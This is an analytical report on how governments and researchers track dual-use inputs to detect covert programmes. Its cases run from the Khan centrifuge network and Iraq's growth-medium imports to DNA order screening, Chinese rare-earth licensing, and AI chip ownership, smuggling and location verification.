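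A witness could see a heavy-water plant without recognising it. In 1949 a man repatriated from the Soviet Union told American interrogators about a rumoured atomic energy plant at Chirchik, near Tashkent, which produced heavy water. He described six brick buildings, each 540 feet long, behind a guarded electric fence. The fence showed that the work was important, but the link to atomic energy came from local rumour.

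### The Khan network and the limits of lists

Centrifuge parts look like a better indicator than heavy water. A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning them at very high speed, and an enrichment plant needs thousands of identical machines. Few other machines need the same set of parts. But most of the individual parts are precisely machined pieces of metal that a customs officer could easily mistake for something else.

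In the 1970s, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco, and he took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. He and his associates later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. To fill Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges, they spread the work among workshops and middlemen in several countries, so that few of the firms saw more than a small part of the machine.

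One of them, the Malaysian company Scomi Precision Engineering, made components and sent them to Dubai. The company said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003, American and British officials had the German-owned ship BBC China diverted to the Italian port of Taranto while it was carrying five containers of these parts from Dubai to Libya. The cargo papers listed them as used machine parts. Libya, which had already been talking secretly to Britain and the United States, gave up its weapons programmes that December. Another container of parts reached Libya in March 2004, and the Libyans reported it themselves.

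The tracking that led to the BBC China seizure started with people, though the seizure is often described as a success for equipment tracking. American and British intelligence had sources inside the network. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had overseen the work at the Malaysian factory, later said he had tipped off the Americans about the shipment. Without such a source, an inspector would have had little reason to choose those five containers from the thousands passing through Dubai.

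Treaty reporting covers some of the same trade. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access in the states that accept it. Every three months, these states must report their exports of listed nuclear equipment and materials, giving the item, quantity, date and intended place of use. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm the delivery, and would have reason to ask questions if the two reports didn't match.

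The list applies some of the same tests as the table. For example, it includes graphite only above a set purity and yearly quantity, which leaves out most ordinary industrial buyers. It covers equipment specially designed or prepared for nuclear use but omits the general machine tools that a workshop would use to make that equipment. This omission would have let Khan's network evade the list by buying ordinary tools and metal and having the sensitive part made in a country with weak controls.

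In October 2003, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Libya had no Additional Protocol in force, so none of them had to report these parts to the IAEA. More than 140 states now have one. Wider membership helps, but a state can report only the exports it knows about, and a government that believes a local factory is making oil equipment will not know it has anything to declare.

### Searching trade records for unknown buyers

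If the description of the goods is unreliable, analysts can look at who trades with whom. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a research group in Washington, tried this in a two-year pilot project. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes the method and results. The project used bills of lading, the shipping documents that name the sender and recipient of a cargo. C4ADS held more than 800 million shipment records from ten providers.

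The team first tried screening by product, using the classifications that export-control lists rely on. This turned up few new suspects because the trade categories were too broad to isolate nuclear goods. It worked better to start with companies already known to have bought for a country's weapons programme. Analysts found every foreign firm that had supplied those companies, then looked for other companies in the same country that bought from the same suppliers.

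C4ADS applied this method to Pakistan in 2019. It started with 55 companies that the American and Japanese governments had listed, and used about 36,000 shipments to identify 3,080 new companies of possible concern. During the research, the US Department of Commerce added at least six of these, or about one in 500, to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to them. C4ADS had marked all six as particularly high-risk. Sharing a supplier is therefore a weak sign by itself, since a good valve maker has many honest customers. The analysts had to rank the companies by other evidence, such as how much of their trade went through the suspicious suppliers.

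The team also used machine learning in two ways. The simpler model matched variant spellings of company names. Trade records may give one company's name in a dozen forms, and a search for the correct name misses the others. The model also compared addresses, goods and trading partners. It roughly doubled the number of shipments the team could attribute to known companies, adding about 12,000, and saved about 200 hours of work. In one weekly batch of 6,179 new shipments, it flagged 46. Analysts rejected two after about an hour of checking and sent out a finished report within two days of the cargo's arrival.

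That model was poor at finding companies nobody had listed, so the team also trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct them. They used the country's trade data, leaving out the known weapons-related companies, so that the network became good at reconstructing ordinary shipments. When they ran it on all 4.3 million rows, it made larger errors on shipments unlike those it had seen. The analysts drew up 50 leads from the shipments with the largest errors, and the US government later listed four of these companies.

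One lead was a firm about half an hour's drive from a research laboratory and enrichment plant. It had no visible presence online or in company registers, and it had been importing lathes, valves, heat exchangers and measuring instruments. It had never traded with a known weapons buyer, so the supplier method would have missed it. During the project, the Commerce Department took action against two of the firm's foreign suppliers, but the shipping records were too vague to show whether any of the goods had needed an export licence.

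Four out of 50 is a good result, since the US government lists only a tiny share of the companies in any country. But it is a rough measure of accuracy, because a listing shows what the government believed about a firm, and American officials may have had the same clues or better ones. Arterburn and colleagues do not report what became of the other 46. The model also searches for unusual trade, and a legitimate company's trade is unusual when it opens its first laboratory. That is acceptable for choosing which 50 companies a person should read about, but the model's results would be a bad basis for sanctions.

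The team's suggestion that proliferators might one day find it impossible to evade detection seems too hopeful, given its own caveats. Governments can withhold trade records, remove details or change the format, and a state that knows outsiders are reading its shipping data has a reason to do so.

### Counting imports in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors can keep count of uranium because it doesn't multiply, but a living culture grows, so a laboratory could declare every sample it owned and have far more a short time later. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, points out that dairies, breweries and drug companies use much the same equipment as a weapons programme would, and that weapons buildings have few outward signs that a satellite could detect. The quantities involved can also be too small to stand out in trade.

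Governments have built less monitoring for biology, partly for these reasons. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it lacks robust ways to assess whether members comply (NTI, 2025). In Harris's volume, Rosner contrasts broad international agreement on restricting nuclear technology with considerable opposition among biologists to limits on access to research findings.

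The best-known success came in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and dismantle Iraq's unconventional weapons. Iraq said that its biological work had been a small defensive project with ten staff and ten research papers. UNSCOM could count Iraq's purchases of growth medium, the nutrient material in which laboratories grow bacteria, even though it had no way to count organisms that Iraq might have grown and destroyed years before. Bacteria use up the medium as they multiply.

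In the autumn of 1994 the inspectors reviewed everything they had and tried to compare the amount of medium Iraq had acquired with the amount it had used. That December they asked foreign governments for sales records. The news agency JTA, citing press reports, said Israel supplied papers on a British company's sale of ten tons.

The UN inspectors' report of April 1995 compared these imports with the needs of Iraqi hospitals, which use the medium to diagnose infections. Iraq reported that its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, but a state purchasing office imported nearly 39,000 kilograms in 1988 alone. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for four or five years, so the hospitals could have used at most about a ton before the guarantee expired, leaving about 38 tons unused.

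The 200-kilogram baseline came from declarations that the inspectors considered imprecise and changeable. This strengthened the case because Iraq had a strong incentive to exaggerate how much its hospitals used, though such unreliable figures would normally be a serious weakness. Even if the true figure had been five times as high, the order would have lasted 39 years.

Iraq called the order a one-off mistake, but the other details didn't fit a mistake either. Hospitals normally receive the medium in packets of a kilogram or less, because it spoils soon after opening, but these imports came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The office had ordered only a few types and left out the ones hospitals used most. The health ministry had also gone on buying its usual small packets through its own import office. Within months of the state office's purchase of two and a quarter tons of two types, the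 ministry bought a few kilograms of the same two, evidently unaware that it was supposed to own tons of them already.

The inspectors then did the flow accounting and found about 22 tons still in storage, which left 17 tons missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed it and the paperwork after the war. None had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq produced documents to support the story and later admitted that officials had "recreated" them.

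Al Hakam, a plant that Iraq said it had built to make animal feed, provided supporting evidence. It had costly safety features that a feed factory would not need. Iraq now called it one of the largest plants of its kind in the world, but had announced nothing about it publicly, and no foreign contractor had ever visited. Iraqi officials had also given the foreign seller of one piece of equipment a false end-user certificate, the document in which a buyer promises who will use a product and where. It named a different organisation and site.

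The inspectors confronted Iraq in February 1995, and Iraq denied everything. On 1 July, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, it admitted for the first time that it had run an offensive biological programme. *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a compilation of UN reports by the Federation of American Scientists, shows that Iraq conceded only that it had produced warfare agents and still denied putting them into weapons. Iraq did not admit to having the weapons until August, after Hussein Kamel, the general who had supervised its military industry, fled the country.

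Import records thus exposed Iraq's production of agents, and the rest came out after a defection. But the records gave a very late warning. Iraq bought the growth medium in 1988, and *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999) reports that it had deployed filled weapons by late 1990. By then a foreign seller's accounts already held the best evidence against Iraq, but nobody with a reason to worry had compared them with the needs of Iraqi hospitals.

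Even afterwards, UNSCOM could not balance Iraq's purchases against its use, because there were signs of further purchases in 1989 and 1990 and Iraq's account of how much it had used was unreliable. In 1999 the UN inspectors reported that there was "no firm basis for either side of such a balance". A large discrepancy had been enough to show that Iraq was lying, but to show that nothing remained, the inspectors would have needed every figure to be right.

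UNSCOM had to include breweries and university laboratories in its monitoring of Iraq. By 1998 it had a biological team of 11 inspectors and was monitoring 1,335 tagged pieces of equipment, and Iraq was making regular declarations for 91 sites. This was possible in a defeated country under a Security Council order, but no other state has accepted anything like it.

### Why the Soviet programme stayed hidden

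The Soviet biological weapons programme was far larger than Iraq's, and Western governments missed most of it for nearly two decades. The Soviet Union helped found the 1972 convention banning such weapons and expanded its own programme at about the same time. According to Smithson, 40 to 50 facilities eventually employed about 65,000 people. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989, revealed a programme ten times the size of American and British estimates.

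The planners of the Soviet biological weapons programme hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medicines and veterinary products. Davis estimates that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of its sites. But some sites exported real products, and an outside analyst would have seen a country building a drug industry, as every large country does.

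The Soviet biological programme's supplies were also mostly Soviet, which is probably the biggest difference from Iraq. The buyer, the seller and the customs officer all worked for the same state. The trade ministry secretly bought some equipment and animals abroad, but no foreign firm's order book would have shown the size of the programme. By contrast, UNSCOM could write to other governments about Iraq, and the analysts who followed Bitterfeld's calcium were tracking a supplier whose workers could take a train to Berlin.

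Staff knew little they could have passed on. New recruits often thought they had joined ordinary research institutes and were puzzled to be told not to talk to people in the laboratory next door. Security officials revealed the programme's purpose to them in stages, and at an early stage told them that the work was purely defensive. Few people ever learned the full extent of the work, even in their own institute.

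Western governments had also stopped looking hard for biological weapons programmes. After President Nixon ended the American one in 1969, agencies closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let experienced staff retire or move on. Davis blames what he calls "nuclear blindness", the belief that only the size of the explosion matters. In 1979, the year of the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, a senior British official still called the biological threat nebulous.

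The programme's inputs failed all four tests in the table, which gives little reason to think better analysts would have found it. They might have found some of it, since 65,000 people need housing, training and a great deal of equipment, and nobody was systematically comparing the Soviet drug industry's size with the drugs it produced. The evidence that finally convinced governments came from people. After Pasechnik defected, British and American experts visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, followed him to the West in 1992. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that the official records remain secret and that even Biopreparat managers were not cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions.

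### Orders for synthetic DNA

Biology now has one commercial input that can reveal something about a buyer's purpose, which is DNA made to order. Many researchers no longer make DNA themselves but send the sequence they need to a company. The order therefore specifies what the customer wants, whereas a drum of growth medium could feed almost any bacterium. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it.

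The larger firms began screening voluntarily, and in 2009 several of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to set common standards. Governments have moved more slowly. In April 2024 the White House science office issued a framework under which researchers with federal funding were to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a biotechnology law. At the start of 2026, screening in all three places still depended mainly on companies choosing to do it or on conditions attached to research money.

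Policy bodies have worried most about coverage. A voluntary system burdens the firms that join and sends their hardest-to-vet customers to the firms that don't. Customer checks vary in quality because verifying a stranger's laboratory takes time and earns the firm nothing. Companies also don't routinely pool their order records, so none can see what a customer has bought elsewhere, which rules out the kind of flow accounting UNSCOM attempted. Desktop machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory could eliminate these orders, and the checks with them unless the manufacturers build the same checks into the machines.

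Screening DNA orders is also mainly a way to block them. A company that receives a worrying order is supposed to refuse it and, in some countries, to tell the authorities. No international body collects the refusals and looks for patterns. Screening is best suited to catching an individual or small group without facilities of its own, since a state programme like the Soviet one would make its own DNA.

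### When the supplier asks the questions

In all of these cases someone had to work out what the buyer was doing, but a state that controls a scarce material can require the buyer to explain. China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. China also dominates the production of gallium, which is used in fast chips and radar.

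These materials do well on two of the tests, because they have few suppliers and often no easy substitute. They do badly on the test of other uses, since the magnets in a missile and an electric car may need the same metals. Export licensing makes up for this weakness by requiring applicants to say who will use the material and for what. In 2025 Western companies complained that Chinese officials were also asking for production details and confidential customer lists. Thousands of these applications, sorted by metal and quantity, would give China a rough map of which foreign firms are developing what, and how fast their demand is growing.

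China has suspended some of its controls under a trade truce with the United States, but most of those that produce this information remain in force. In April 2025 it began requiring case-by-case licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which strengthen magnets. Global Rift reports that this requirement was still in force in December 2026.

The wider rules that China announced in October 2025 are on hold. They would have added five more rare earths and covered products made abroad with Chinese material, so China could have questioned companies further down the supply chain. They also required individual review for research on advanced chips and on AI with potential military uses, so applicants would have had to identify the kind of research that a rival would want to know about. China first paused the rules for a year, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the pause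 to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported.

A separate suspension covers two measures from 2024, China's general ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and its tighter checks on the users of graphite. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reported that both measures would stay suspended until 27 January 2027. China kept its ban on selling dual-use goods to American military users, so exporters still have to find out who their American customers are.

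Buyers can lie on these forms, as Iraq did on its end-user certificate, and they have a strong incentive to look for suppliers who ask fewer questions. The ban on military users also keeps China from getting some of the most interesting information, because an American missile maker that knows it will be refused has no reason to apply, and so never tells it how much dysprosium it needs.

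## Where do AI chips go after they are sold?

Most AI chips go to a few very large American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who makes, owns and uses AI hardware. Outsiders can also say roughly who bought most of the rest. They less often know which building a chip is in, and seldom know who is running experiments on it.

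### Why the supply chain makes tracking possible

Nvidia designs the graphics processing units (GPUs) that provide most of the world's AI computing power, but other companies manufacture them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows how few companies this manufacturing depends on. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the advanced logic, the part of the chip that does the calculating. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the logic with data. No other firm can yet match TSMC's scale in advanced packaging, which joins the logic to the memory.

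Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so analysts can start counting there. Khan's network, by contrast, could spread its centrifuge order among ordinary machine shops. Analysts can also check their chip counts against component supplies, since a designer can't ship more chips than it has memory for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much logic, memory and packaging the leading designers use.

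AI chips therefore have few suppliers, like Bitterfeld's calcium, but unlike the calcium they have many innocent uses. The same chip can run a customer-service chatbot or train a model for a military laboratory. AI chips also have substitutes. By April 2026 the Chinese technology company Huawei had, at least nominally, overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China. Chips that China makes for itself never pass through foreign customs.

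A chipmaker may also be wrong about who is buying its chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. If the allegation is true, TSMC could have counted every chip correctly and still recorded those chips under the wrong customers' names.

### Accounting for 20.2 million

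In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten accounted for the flow of AI chips as part of a study of how states might enforce an agreement on AI. They used Epoch AI's estimates of the global stock of these chips around the end of 2025.

| Owner | Millions |
|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI names | 15.7 |
| Chinese customers, as a group | 1.12 |
| Other owners | 3.36 |
| Total | 20.2 |

Excluding the named companies' holdings, about 4.5 million remain. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could probably trace much of this too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

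The "chips" in this count must be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which puts the total at about 20 million in the same unit. Epoch AI converts a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the figure for an H100. The number of chips can differ greatly from the number of H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. An analyst needs the number of H100-equivalents to estimate what a cluster could do, while a customs officer looking for boxes needs the number of chips.

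A hidden cluster can't contain more chips than are missing, so the largest one can have at most a million H100-equivalents. It is probably much smaller, because the missing chips are unlikely to all be in one place. The limit rules out a hidden cluster with as much computing power as Google, but not one that matches xAI, a leading American AI company that had about 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

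The figure of a million is also a plausible judgement, not a calculation. Epoch AI's "other" owners include smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, scientific laboratories and ordinary businesses, most of which have no reason to hide. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud companies, had 850 megawatts of working data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts, so CoreWeave alone could account for about 850,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the row's total.

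A more serious difficulty is that nobody has traced the 15.7 million chips one by one. Epoch AI mostly estimates production from the sellers' revenue and average prices, then divides it among buyers using financial disclosures and analysts' reports. For example, it raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's sales from about 11% to 13%, because the lower share would have meant that Nvidia was getting a shrinking part of Meta's investment budget in 2025, when Meta was spending heavily on AI. This reasoning is sensible, but the result is still an estimate of what Meta bought.

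The "other" row is whatever remains after all the subtractions, so it collects their errors. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) announced that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips properly, which had inflated the row by about a million H100-equivalents. This one mistake added as many unaccounted-for chips as there are in Koopmanschap and Barten's whole remainder.

The limit is also going out of date. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. If one chip in twenty remained untraced, the same growth rate would raise the untraced total from one million H100-equivalents to 2.6 million within a year.

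Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI also maps individual data centres, partly from satellite images. By September 2026, its *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power at 86 sites, so the public map shows no building for more than half. The limit of a million assumes that no known owner is hiding anything. If a government secretly took over 50,000 chips from a domestic cloud company, they would still be counted in that company's row and the remainder wouldn't change.

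### Smuggled chips

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers nevertheless brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

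The estimate combines two methods. In the first, researchers added up the cases of diversion in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling brought the total to about 530,000. In the second, they multiplied the number of dealers in the Chinese grey market by the volume each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000. The two results are encouragingly close, but each method had a very wide range.

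The share of smuggling that is detected is the hardest number to choose in the method based on known cases. Epoch AI's middle value is 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. No one knows whether chip smugglers are caught as often as tax evaders. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total, one involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed. If either turned out to be much smaller than reported, the estimate would have to come down.

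Customs records provide a partial check on the smuggling estimate. Epoch AI's import data suggest that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. The ownership data would give China a similar share, almost 9% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, if the estimated 660,000 smuggled ones are counted along with the 1.12 million recorded for Chinese customers. Without the smuggled chips, China's share would be only 5.5%. The check is partial because the same organisation produced both figures and the periods differ a little.

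A mismatch between two countries' records of the same trade can also be a sign of smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares such records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion. Smugglers have good reason to mislead customs officers at the port of departure, but much less reason to do so in China, where selling these chips is legal. Such gaps can have innocent causes, as when an exporter lists goods under Hong Kong and the importer lists them under the country they came from, but a gap this large in server trade still needs explaining.

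C4ADS, the Washington research group that searched Pakistan's trade records for nuclear buyers, has found some individual transactions. Its September report, *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), draws on Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company registers. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China.

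The university purchases were small parts of large orders. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that the contracts covered many products and vendors and that the sellers were often regional dealers with no established licence to sell Nvidia's products. The buyers were in at least six cities, from Beijing to Kunming.

The purchase is interesting because a Chinese institution recorded it where a foreigner could read it, although fifty-six chips are too few for a serious attempt to train a leading model. Khan's suppliers labelled centrifuge parts as used machinery, but a Chinese university has less need to disguise a purchase that is legal at home. Such records seem to be common. Costello (2026), at the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. Many of the notices named the Nvidia product.

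Kondi says that the C4ADS findings "almost certainly understate" the trade. The government records covered only six months, and the analysts counted only chips that a document explicitly mentioned. The gap in the Malaysian figures is about 240 times the value of the 50 shipments, which suggests that the undercount is very large. C4ADS's method can identify some of the buyers and show how the goods travel, but it can't give even a rough total.

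Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025, according to press reports that Kondi cites. C4ADS traced its ownership through company registers and found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Even if they do, that doesn't show that any chips went to China.

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents, could have gone to China, but they could also have been in a warehouse or at a site that Nvidia hadn't visited. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

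### Timing a signal

An inspector could settle a case like Megaspeed's by visiting every site and reading the serial numbers, but there are too many chips to do this routinely. Location verification can help inspectors choose which sites to visit. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a signal. The chip answers with a coded proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the answer takes.

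Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark sends a signal to a chip and receives the reply 3 milliseconds later, the round trip is at most 600 kilometres, so the chip is within 300 kilometres of the landmark. A round trip through fibre between a landmark in Singapore and a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

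The test gives only a maximum distance. Cables take detours and networks get busy, so a chip 20 kilometres away might still take 10 milliseconds to answer. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is far away. To reduce the effect of delays, the operator can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest result.

The precision needed depends on the place. The area within 300 kilometres of Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, but that hardly matters when checking whether a chip is in China. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip would have to reply to a landmark there in well under 2 milliseconds to rule out China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

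GPS would be more precise than timed signals, but it is too weak to get through a data centre's walls. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 think tank paper, adds that timed signals are harder to fake, because a cheat can delay an answer but can't make it travel faster than light. But the check relies on the chip's identity code staying secret, since otherwise another device could answer in its place. A chip also won't answer if its owner has disconnected it from the internet.

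*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared timed signals, inspections and other ways of locating a chip on whether their results are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It favored a central system of timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET thought this system more robust than other kinds of geolocation, inventory software or video inspections, and cheaper than relying on visits as the number of chips grows.

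CSET cautiously endorses the system, which it expects to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs at a price that is "feasible but non-trivial". But it also finds significant shortcomings that reduce the net value, and it thinks they have received too little attention. IAPS was more optimistic about the price in 2024, when it estimated that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The two estimates may cover different things, since inspectors cost more than landmark servers.

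CSET is right to treat the results as leads. If 1% of 100,000 chips failed to respond in a given week because of repairs, power cuts or bad connections, officials would get 1,000 alarms even if no chips had been smuggled. The system would be most useful when many chips from one shipment stopped responding together.

### The industry's objections

Congress has been considering whether to require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and on 28 June 2026 *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding similar provisions to a larger House bill. When CSET published its report in September, location verification was still a proposal.

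Legislative text from Representative Bill Huizenga would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on AI chips for foreign data centres. The mechanism could be a timed signal, a regular on-site audit, or a statement from a trustworthy American company that all its chips are accounted for. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. For tracking chip flows, this record might be more useful than the signals, because it would replace estimates based on company revenue with a list.

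Nvidia's slogan against such laws was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." On this view, a feature that lets officials find a chip might also let someone disable it or spy on it. Supporters reply in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids these features. Huizenga's version says that nothing in the section directs the department to require a kill switch or anything else that hinders the chip, which is a little weaker than banning them. Still, a timed reply reveals only a rough distance, and the chip doesn't have to disclose the data it is processing.

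Foreign customers may not be reassured. In August 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips contained location tracking and could be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). True or not, the claims gave Chinese buyers a reason to choose Huawei. Huizenga's text addresses this worry by letting the department waive the requirement if it places an undue burden on American competitiveness.

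Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because the chips are inside servers in complicated facilities. Supporters of tracking answer that the chips already have the necessary communication hardware and would need only a software update.

Nvidia has since weakened the practical objection. On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs must use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, the tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and BIS uses the records in its audits. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

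The tool now covers more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone is reported to have imported. Nvidia both sells the chips and does the checking, so it would lose a customer by reporting a large buyer. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid such conflicts of interest.

Honest dealers worry that extra checks will cause delays. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia, said that new US rules risked "vilifying an entire region". His Malaysian customers had already passed background checks and now faced another layer of them. But he also said that his company would gladly adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped those customers get approval, which suggests that dealers will accept verification much more readily when it speeds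 up a licence.

A cheaper proposal, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that their information brings in and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Sen. Mark Warner's office announced in May that the Senate had passed the bill unanimously (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). At that point it still needed House approval and the president's signature. A warehouse worker who sees labels being changed may have better information than any landmark server can provide, and insiders provided the original tips about Bitterfeld and the BBC China.

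### Rented computing

A chip's owner can keep it at its declared location and still let someone else use it. In 2025 INF Tech, a company in Shanghai, gained access to 2,300 Nvidia GPUs that it could not legally have imported. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the GPUs belonged to a company in Jakarta. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal. A location check would have correctly placed every chip in Indonesia, but an analyst who relied on it alone would have credited the computing power to the wrong country.

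Renting is normal in AI, so it doesn't suggest that anyone is hiding something. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so two of the world's most important laboratories barely appear in a list of chip owners. For the same reason, the estimates of China's share leave out whatever Chinese companies rent abroad. In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of who uses computing power, but only for five leading developers.

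In the earlier cases, inputs were used where they were delivered, so tracking an input to its destination also located its users. The calcium sent to Elektrostal was for the people working there, and Iraq's growth medium could feed bacteria only where the drums were. But a chip's user can be on another continent and can change overnight without anything crossing a border. Even an analyst who knows the user may not know whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer the public's questions. The cloud company holds most of the remaining evidence, in its contracts, payments and records of use.

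The Commerce Department has now tried to make those companies responsible for knowing their customers. BIS (2026) says that its new rule, in force since 19 November, is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on shipping chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, and it covers chips already abroad if their owner later uses them to serve such companies.

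"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. INF Tech's 2,300 newer and faster chips would have been far above it.

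The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, though it exempts qualifying American companies. It makes it harder for a chip factory to treat an order from an unapproved designer as harmless, which might catch front companies like those Huawei allegedly used.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the department's claims about the legality of these older arrangements are contestable. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January and could still change it.

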